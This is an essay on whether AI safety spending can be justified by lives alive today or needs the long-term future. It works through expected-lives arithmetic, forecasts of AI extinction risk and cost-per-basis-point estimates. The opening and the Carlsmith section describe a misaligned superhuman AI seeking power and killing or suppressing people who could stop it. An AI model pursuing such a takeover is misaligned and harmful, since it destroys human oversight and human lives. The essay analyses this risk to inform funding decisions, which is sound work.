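# Low probabilities of AI catastrophe: when the case for AI safety spending needs the long-term future

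## Two ways to count the cost of an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by artificial intelligence that kills a large share of humanity. Some writers count only human extinction, while others set the threshold at five billion deaths or a tenth of all people. The scenario they discuss most is a takeover, in which developers build an AI system far more capable than any human, and the system pursues goals they did not intend and kills or permanently suppresses the people who could stop it.

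Governments, companies and charitable foundations spend money to make an AI catastrophe less likely. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) divide this work into technical research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and policy work, which aims to keep countries and companies cooperating. People usually call both kinds of work AI safety.

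There are two reasons to spend money on AI safety. An AI catastrophe would kill people who are alive today, and if it killed everyone, it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. Many supporters of this spending accept both reasons and never need to separate them. The difference matters when decision-makers doubt that possible future people should count for much, or answer to taxpayers or donors who doubt it. They then need to know whether saving people alive today is enough to justify the spending.

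### Who counts

On the present-person view, a policy should be judged only, or almost only, by its effects on people already alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calls this the "person-affecting perspective". He contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which also counts every generation whose existence depends on what people choose now. (Philosophers also use "person-affecting" for a wider family of views, some of which give weight to people not yet born.) Thornley, in *Summary*, a short guide to Greaves and MacAskill's paper, describes the attitude as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no great loss to anyone.

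Someone who holds this view leaves out only people who do not yet exist. She can care equally about eight billion strangers, and she can care about what happens to today's newborns eighty years from now, so the view is neither selfish nor short-sighted.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority. Strong longtermism says it should be *the* key priority. MacAskill drew this distinction in a reply to Scott Alexander's 2022 blog post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He prefers to promote the weaker claim, partly because he is more confident of it and partly because he thinks the two recommend the same actions most of the time at present levels of spending. In their joint paper, Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong version, which holds that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future,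 meaning everything from roughly a hundred years on.

Many people hold views between these positions. They care about their children and grandchildren, including those not yet born, but care little about trillions of possible people in distant millennia. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, values living people somewhat more than people in the near future and significantly more than people in the distant future. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* says the risks from advanced AI deserve attention because they are very large and very neglected, but is "less sold" on working on them if they were very small. The philosopher Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, gives a principled reason for an intermediate view. He argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives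 less authentic and less meaningful, though he also thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

### The lives-saved formula

One formula covers the present-person side of the calculation:

**expected present lives saved = risk reduction × people alive**

Risk reduction is how much the spending lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 present lives in expectation.

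The expected 8,000 lives saved are an average over all the ways events could go. In one case in a million the programme saves everybody, and in the rest it changes nothing. The average is useful for comparing the programme with, say, a malaria campaign that saves 8,000 people fairly reliably. Some people object to treating a long shot and a near-certainty as equals whenever the averages match, and the objection becomes stronger as the probability shrinks.

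The formula assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. If it kills a tenth of humanity, the result shrinks to a tenth, so 8,000 becomes 800. On the present-person view, no other correction is needed. For a longtermist, the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone is much bigger, as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out by comparing a nuclear war that kills nearly all of humanity with one that kills all of it. The journalist Matthew Yglesias retells the case in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, where the smaller war kills 99.9% of people. The survivors could repopulate the world and have another industrial revolution, so over 10,000 years the two wars could differ by hundreds of billions of people. If we count only people alive at the time of the war, the difference is about 8 million deaths out of 8 billion people.

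### Baseline risk and risk reduction

Baseline risk is the probability of AI catastrophe over a stated period if nobody makes the proposed investment. Risk reduction is how much the investment lowers that probability, and confusing the two produces large errors. A high baseline risk does not show that any particular grant lowers it, though the reduction cannot be larger than the baseline.

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe, as bad as extinction or worse, over the coming century. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen, which lowers its probability by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. The formula uses this reduction, not the 0.1% baseline, and gives 80,000 present lives saved in expectation, at $12,500 each. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative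 evidence on what AI safety work achieves, and they deliberately chose low values for both inputs.

Percentages can also be misread, because a 1% cut in risk can mean one percentage point or one percent of the existing risk. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) met this problem in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* ("x-risks" are existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future). He borrowed an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a certain budget could cut AI risk by 1%, but could not tell which meaning was intended. One percentage point would save 80 million present lives in expectation, while one percent of his assumed 10% baseline would save 8 million. He chose the smaller reading as the more reasonable. Stating every risk reduction in percentage points or basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) avoids the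 ambiguity.

### What future people do to the sum

Counting future generations means replacing the number of people alive with the number who might ever live. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of that number is 100 trillion, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth, lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, and has 10 billion people per century. Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious computer programs, is ten billion times larger.

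Even on the cautious estimate, the one-in-a-million programme saves 100 million future lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 present ones. The table applies the same calculation to a programme costing $1 billion, at four levels of success.

| Fall in extinction risk | Present lives saved (expected) | Cost per present life | Cost per life, counting 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
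| 1 percentage point | 80 million | $12.50 | a tenth of a cent |
| 1 basis point | 800,000 | $1,250 | 10 cents |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125,000 | $10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12.5 million | $1,000 |

Including future people multiplies the benefit by 12,500 in every row, but it changes the decision only in some of them. Greaves and MacAskill take $4,000 as the cost of saving a life by giving out insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions. In the top two rows the AI programme is more cost-effective than bednets on either count, so someone who ignores future people would fund it as readily as a longtermist. In the bottom two rows it is far less cost-effective than bednets if only living people matter, but still more cost-effective if the 100 trillion future people matter too. The example with the 0.1% baseline falls in between. It costs $12,500 per present life, about three times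 as much as bednets, but only about a dollar per life when future people are included.

Intermediate views give results fairly close to those of the present-person view. Suppose someone gives full weight to everyone alive now or born in the next hundred years, and none to anyone born later. At 10 billion births per century, her count rises from 8 billion to 18 billion people, and the one-in-a-million programme saves 18,000 lives in expectation instead of 8,000. This increase of a little over twofold can justify a proposal that only just fails on present lives, but not one that fails by a factor of thirty, as the one in the third row does against bednets.

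The thesis to test is that the two views both support large AI safety spending when the risk is high and near, but disagree when it is low or distant. The size of the risk matters because a programme cannot remove more risk than there is. Removing one percent of a 10% risk lowers it by ten basis points, while removing one percent of a 0.01% risk lowers it by a hundredth of a basis point.

### Why the date matters

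The formula uses the number of people alive now, which is right only if the catastrophe comes soon. A catastrophe in 2095 would mostly kill people who are not yet born. Someone aged 31 in 2026 would be 100 by then, and many people alive today would already have died of other causes.

A comment under Lifland's post separates two effects of a later catastrophe. Fewer of today's people would still be alive, and those who were would have fewer years left to lose. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at about 40 years, from a global life expectancy of roughly 73 and a median age a little over 30. As a rough illustration, suppose today's 8 billion people die at a steady pace over the next 80 years, which gives the same 40-year average. A catastrophe in 2036 would then kill 7 billion of them and destroy about three quarters as many years of their lives as one today.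 A catastrophe in 2095 would kill about 1.1 billion of them, most with only a few years to live, and destroy about 2% as many years.

A probability of catastrophe "by 2100" overstates the case based on people alive today unless one accounts for how the risk is spread over the decades. The date makes almost no difference to a longtermist, since 100 trillion future lives are at stake whichever year the catastrophe happens.

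Bostrom argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could cure most disease and ageing, so a proposal that would delay advanced AI as well as make it safer should also count the people who die during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.8 percentage-point risk of killing everyone. In his simplest model, which compares launching at once with never launching, launching raises the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97%. That figure depends on his assumption that success would extend the average remaining life to 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. The lives-saved formula therefore suits research and safeguards that leave the arrival date of AI roughly unchanged. A proposal to pause development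 also needs an estimate of what people would lose by waiting.

### Who holds what

Alexander and Nanda are the best-known defenders of the claim that the case for working on AI risk rarely depends on the long-term future. Alexander thinks that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons seldom reach different conclusions in practice, and Nanda thinks a 1% chance of AI-caused extinction within his lifetime is enough to justify the work. Yglesias agrees with them that the main disagreement is empirical. If extinction within 20 to 40 years were likely, he argues, people of almost any moral outlook would want to stop it. Lifland replied that prioritizing such risks may require caring about future people after all, because he roughly estimates that the cost-effectiveness of AI work is within one or two orders of magnitude of that of the best alternatives. MacAskill, answering Alexander,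 said that even if the two camps agree, it is "a very fragile state of affairs". They were all writing in 2022, and they disagree mostly about the size of the risk and what money can do about it, both of which can be estimated, though poorly.

### Judging a proposal

Someone who has to decide whether present people alone justify an AI safety investment can proceed as follows.

1. Choose a baseline risk, and write down the period it covers and the death toll it refers to. Keep only the part of the risk that falls while today's people are still alive.
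2. Estimate how much of that risk the money removes, in percentage or basis points, and multiply by the number of people alive.
3. Compare the cost per life with the threshold, the lowest baseline risk or risk reduction at which benefits to present people justify the sum. For public money the yardstick is the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use for one expected death prevented, which they infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of dying. For charitable money it is the price of saving a life by the best alternative.
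4. Run the numbers again with a sceptic's probabilities, such as those of superforecasters, people with a measured record of very accurate short-range forecasts of world events. Anyone who gives future generations no weight can stop here.
5. If the proposal falls short, add future generations and see how much of the case now rests on them. That part is the longtermist residual.
6. Check the residual for fanaticism, the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough good always beats a certain modest good.
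7. Decide whether to fund the whole proposal, only the part that present people justify, or none of it.

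## Which probability of catastrophe to use

Most published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe fall between about one in a thousand and one in two. They vary partly because people disagree about how AI will develop, and partly because people are estimating different things. Some estimates count a permanent loss of human control as well as deaths, and the periods they cover range from three years to a century.

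### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most often quoted low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in mixed teams, where they read each other's arguments and revised their forecasts. The institute paid prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

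Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran past 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the most accurate guesses earned the highest scores.

The tournament had two definitions of disaster. In a catastrophe, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. In an extinction, AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

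| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260. The AI experts' figure is eight times as high, and for 2030 the two groups' figures differ by a factor of 200. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, of all the dangers considered, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

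The teams' written arguments help explain why the superforecasters' extinction figure is so much lower than their catastrophe figure. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that people would fight back. Those who were more worried pointed to bioweapons, attacks on supply chains and AI systems that improve themselves, and added that such a system might need to succeed only once.

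Superforecasters also doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do, would arrive soon. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they gave it a 1% chance of existing by 2030 and 13% by 2070. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. So the superforecasters' low estimate depends partly on when they expect AGI to arrive, and later evidence can correct that forecast.

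Few participants changed their minds about the risk, even among the most active and despite the prizes. Several blamed the format in comments under the announcement. One said he waited more than a week for replies to written notes and had forgotten the details by then, and another wanted live calls to get at the underlying assumptions. The institute also found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI.

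### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with 22 people and much closer contact between the two sides. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the exercise. Eleven participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A takeover that killed billions but left a large population and a growing economy would not have counted.

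The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and shift their views the most. One of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. The two sides expected broadly similar things in the years to 2030 but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics relied more on the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

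The two groups gave much closer answers to a broader question with a longer deadline. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. The sceptics' figure for 2100 is therefore low partly because they think the harm would come later or take another form. On the present-person view, harm centuries from now does not count.

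### What the institute's panel has found since

The 2022 medians are four years old, and superforecasters have since substantially revised their views on the speed of AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the April and May 2026 round, in which the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' 2050. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their rating of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

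These answers allow a rough update of the 2022 extinction figure. If the total risk is 0.225% with a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the risk given AGI by 2070 is 1%, then the risk without AGI by 2070 must be about 0.11%. In the 2026 answers, the chance of AGI by 2070 ranges from 40% to 80%. With the other two numbers fixed, the risk of extinction by 2100 rises to between 0.5% and 0.8%. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the calculation mixes medians from different people and different definitions of AGI. But it suggests that if the superforecasters changed their minds about the pace of AI and not about its dangers, their figure would roughly double or triple.

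The panel first published forecasts of AI catastrophe in 2026, from a round held between 19 May and 10 June. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* again defines the event as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but it reports separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and at 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid one. These forecasts do not replace the tournament's 0.38% or 3%, because those are probabilities of extinction.

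Combining the two scenarios into one probability requires an estimate of how likely each one is. The panel's best-known figure for this, the 23% that experts gave the rapid scenario in the first round, is easy to misuse. The question's wording made it a forecast of how panel members would later answer, not a plain probability of the scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out the problem. Using 23% anyway, and treating every other outcome as slow progress, would give a 3.8% risk of catastrophe by 2100.

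### Researchers, Ord and people inside the companies

AI researchers as a group give higher figures than superforecasters, though most of them answered a broader question. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One version of the question asks for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method argues that people underrate the survey's rigour because of misunderstandings.

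In the 2023 edition, the median answer to that question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of people who attended an event about AI risk at Harvard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey's own paper, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

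AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, about a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or about one in ten. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. The question sets no deadline, so the 10% is not an estimate for 2100 or any other year.

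In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2120. He defines that as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. This 10% is one person's considered judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows more of his working. Hadshar reproduces four of his steps, all for the period to 2070:

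- a 65% chance that people can build AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically in the world;
- an 80% chance that there are strong incentives to deploy them;
- a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive;
- a 65% chance that some deployed systems then seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.

Multiplying these gives about 14%. He reached 5% after including the steps from that much damage to permanent loss of control. A reader who disagrees can change one input and see the effect, but an argument with many steps can mislead if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

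The highest recent figures come from people who work, or have worked, at AI companies. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda, whose 2022 argument needed only a 1% risk, now says at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half. Both spoke in interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published and that the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises. Palisade says it found interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part. *Will AI kill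 us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also notes that Irving gave no deadline.

How an organiser recruits respondents can affect their estimates more than how much they know. Before the Harvard event began, the audience's mean estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%. Most people who attend a talk on AI risk already take it seriously, and the same is true, to a lesser degree, of people who agree to an interview about it.

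### Whose forecasts deserve more weight

Superforecasters' accuracy has been measured, though mostly over periods of up to two years, and few AI experts have a comparable record. Superforecasters are also less likely to share the assumptions of a single professional community. In the tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too, which suggests that general pessimism accounts for some of the gap between experts and superforecasters.

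The reciprocal scores point the same way. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median probability of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The equivalent AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. Hadshar is rightly cautious about this result. These top groups included only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. Superforecasters also scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. High scores may therefore reflect familiarity with a group more than insight into AI.

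The case for discounting the superforecasters' estimates rests mainly on what has happened since the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* announces a report on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the figures below, which are the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI result that occurred.

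| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four failures followed from language models improving faster than people expected, so they are not separate. Over all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups failed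 to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

The institute's most important finding for choosing a baseline risk was that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, up to the end of the century. This weakens the main reason for deferring to superforecasters on extinction, and it equally weakens the argument that their mistakes about AI benchmarks prove the worried experts right. Those mistakes were about the speed of progress, and none of the 38 answers bears directly on whether a very capable system would kill people.

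Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In the spring 2026 round, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. After an earlier round of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute warned in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

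Other forecasters with strong records are also more worried than the average superforecaster. A commenter under the tournament announcement gave the forecasting team Samotsvety and the prediction site Metaculus as examples. Thirteen Samotsvety members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover might not kill everyone, so this figure is not comparable with 0.38%, but it shows that skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates.

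People's estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a much weaker effect among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and among experts, who mostly had settled views already. Both guesses are plausible, but they were untested when he wrote. AI researchers' answers also vary with wording. In the newest AI Impacts survey, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected every occupation to become automatable only by 2098, although the two questions sound nearly the same.

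The superforecasters' figure for 2030, one in a million, is the least reliable number in the tournament table, because few people can tell by introspection whether they believe a risk is one in a million or one in ten thousand. People have more practice judging probabilities like 0.38% and 3%, though still not much.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that superforecasters and experts might both be wrong, but that people can start from their numbers and say whether they are more or less concerned. The tournament also showed that a low estimate does not settle what to fund. When participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

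### Four misreadings and their effect on the number

People often quote a catastrophe figure as if it were an extinction figure, or the reverse. Superforecasters gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, so confusing the two changes the probability by a factor of more than five. Multiplying 8 billion people by 2.13% gives 170 million deaths, which greatly overstates the expected toll because a catastrophe in the tournament's sense may kill only 10% of people. At that minimum toll, the 2026 panel's 10% risk in the rapid scenario means an expected loss of 1% of humanity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, compared with about 800 million deaths in the tournament. Using that lower threshold, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic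 results by 2030.

Existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive but never regain control. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review, *The Extinction Tournament*, gives Ord's 16% as a figure for extinction by 2100, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe from all causes by 2120. His estimate for AI alone is 10%. The AI Impacts surveys also cover both extinction and permanent loss of control. For a longtermist the distinction may matter little, since either outcome destroys most of the future's value. On the present-person view, preventing a loss of control that would kill nobody saves no lives, although it may matter in other ways.

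The third error is to read "by 2100" as if it meant soon. Superforecasters thought extinction was 3,800 times less likely by 2030 than by 2100, and AI experts thought it was 150 times less likely. The Los Angeles Times article makes a similar mistake. Its body reports Hubinger's 10% as a risk "within the next decade", but its opening summary says "this decade", which has only three or four years left.

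The fourth error is to mix medians with means. A few very high answers raise the mean but barely change the median. Comparing the researchers' 2023 median of 5% with their newest mean of 18.3% would suggest that their estimates had more than tripled in one year. In fact, the median doubled and the mean rose by about two percentage points.

The median protects against careless or extreme answers, which matters in an emailed survey that most people ignored. But a decision-maker who does not know which of several serious forecasters to believe should average their probabilities, because the expected number of deaths depends on that average. If she gives the 2023 sceptics, at 0.12%, a 90% chance of being right and the concerned group, at 20%, a 10% chance, her own probability should be about 2.1%, or 17 times the sceptics' figure.

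### Turning a published figure into a baseline risk

A test based on people alive today requires two more corrections to the tournament figures. The first removes the deaths of people not yet born. Under the earlier rough assumption that today's population dies at a steady pace over 80 years, about 83% will still be alive in 2040 and 39% in 2075. Most of the superforecasters' extinction risk falls after 2050, so this correction cuts their figure by more than half.

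The other correction adds catastrophes short of extinction. The last column of the table is calculated with the minimum toll of 10% for each, so its figures are low estimates.

| Group (2022 medians) | Extinction by 2100 | Share of today's people expected to die in an extinction | The same, with lesser catastrophes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| AI experts | 3% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

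Subtracting one median from another is not strictly valid, so the second digit in these figures means little. The superforecasters' row gives about 21 million expected deaths among people now alive, and the experts' row gives about 170 million.

Neither row deserves full trust. The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI, and their newer forecasts imply a higher risk than they gave in 2022. The experts were few, many came from a community already worried about AI, and their better forecasts of AI progress are weak evidence of whether AI would kill people. Someone who thinks the superforecasters are three times as likely to be right as the experts would put the probability of extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the expected loss among people now alive at about 0.7%, or 60 million people. Someone who prefers the 10% figures from Ord or the researcher surveys must first decide how much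 of that 10% is risk of death.

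## How much risk a given sum removes

The expected benefit of AI safety spending depends on both the baseline risk and how much a given sum reduces it. A programme that removes a quarter of a 0.4% risk saves 8 million people alive today in expectation, while one that has no effect on a 30% risk saves nobody. Published estimates of the reduction differ far more than estimates of the baseline risk do.

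### Relative and absolute reductions

The lives-saved formula uses the absolute fall in risk, but people often describe a programme by the share of the existing risk it removes. A programme that removes a tenth of the AI experts' 3% lowers the probability of extinction by 30 basis points and saves 24 million present lives. Removing a tenth of the superforecasters' 0.38% lowers it by only 3.8 basis points and saves 3 million. If the programme costs $10 billion, the price per life rises from about $420 to about $3,300, although the programme removes the same share of the risk in both cases.

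Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds the same effect in an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. Under one policy, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, and customers lose about two months' worth of service. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

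The same sacrifice therefore lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in the dangerous case and 11 in the milder one. The accumulated hazard for a probability *p* is −ln(1 − *p*), and the policy roughly halves it in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the dangerous case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the milder one. Halving the hazard behind a 0.38% risk would lower that risk by only about 0.19 percentage points. Gan calls the numbers a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk, so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure what safety research achieves.

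Applying the same relative reduction to both baselines assumes that the programme works equally well in each, which depends on why the lower baseline is low. Part of the reason is that the superforecasters doubted AGI would arrive soon. If that is the main reason, safety work can still prevent the same share of catastrophes in the futures where AGI does arrive, and the eightfold loss is about right. But if the risk is low because developers will fix the ordinary problems themselves, the remaining dangers are the ones that are harder to prevent. The programme would then remove a smaller share of the risk, and the loss would be more than eightfold.

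### How people estimate the reduction

Nobody can measure the reduction directly, because, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) points out, a randomised trial would need several copies of the world, some with the programme and some without. An estimator can instead imagine 10,000 worlds like ours, of which 300 end in extinction by 2100 if the AI experts are right, and 38 if the superforecasters are. The estimator then judges in how many of those worlds the programme would have changed the outcome. Each world saved is one basis point of risk removed. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, ten of the 10,000 worlds suffer a catastrophe and $1 billion saves 1% of them. That is a tenth of a world, or 0.1 basis points, so removing one basis point of risk costs $10 billion.

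The method's estimates are only as reliable as the estimator's intuition. In a 2021 online discussion, one commenter imagined that the roughly 100 researchers then working on existential risk had vanished, along with everything they had produced. The commenter would then have been at least twice as worried about AI. With Ord's 10% risk from AI, this would mean the researchers had removed about ten percentage points. NunoSempere thinks two percentage points is a reasonable upper limit on what the whole AI safety community has achieved.

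That discussion was an informal survey. Linch, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) how much effective altruists should be willing to pay to lower existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Linch favored funding projects at about $100 million per basis point and leaned against funding them at about $1 billion. Linch reached these figures by taking one project that funders had come to see as worthwhile and working backwards from its price. In 2022 Linch called the figures "relatively off-the-cuff" and worried that other people would base large decisions on them.

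Most of the other answers also describe willingness to pay. One respondent multiplied 7 billion people by 0.01% and by $5,000, a typical price for saving a life through global health charities, and got $3.5 billion. Another quoted Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose figure of $200 trillion for saving the world works out to $20 billion per basis point. Commenters added that she was describing research on faster responses to new pathogens as a conservative lower bound, and that she thought AI work was more cost-effective.

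None of these answers shows that a basis point of risk can be removed for that price. NunoSempere illustrates the difference between value and price with headphones. Good ones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Removing a basis point of risk could likewise be worth $3.5 billion and cost either $30 million or $30 billion.

Linch's question also used an unusually wide definition of existential risk, which covers any outcome in which intelligent life permanently loses more than half of its potential value. Removing a basis point of that risk does not necessarily save 800,000 present lives, because some projects aim to help survivors rebuild after a disaster, and those save far fewer present people than projects that prevent it.

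A third approach starts from the size of the field. NunoSempere assumes that AI safety work has so far lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, and that the field has 300 to 10,000 people, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked for three to seven years on average. Dividing the total cost by the reduction in risk gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. SoGive, which commissioned the work a few years before he published it, suspected that the effect and the cost per person could be higher, and the field smaller.

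The mean of his cost estimates is misleadingly high. It is $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median, because in some simulated cases the field achieves almost nothing. A funder with a fixed budget should instead average the risk removed per dollar, which comes to 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7 million per basis point.

Field-size estimates also give the average effect of past work, but a donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* illustrates the difference with researchers: 500 should have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000.

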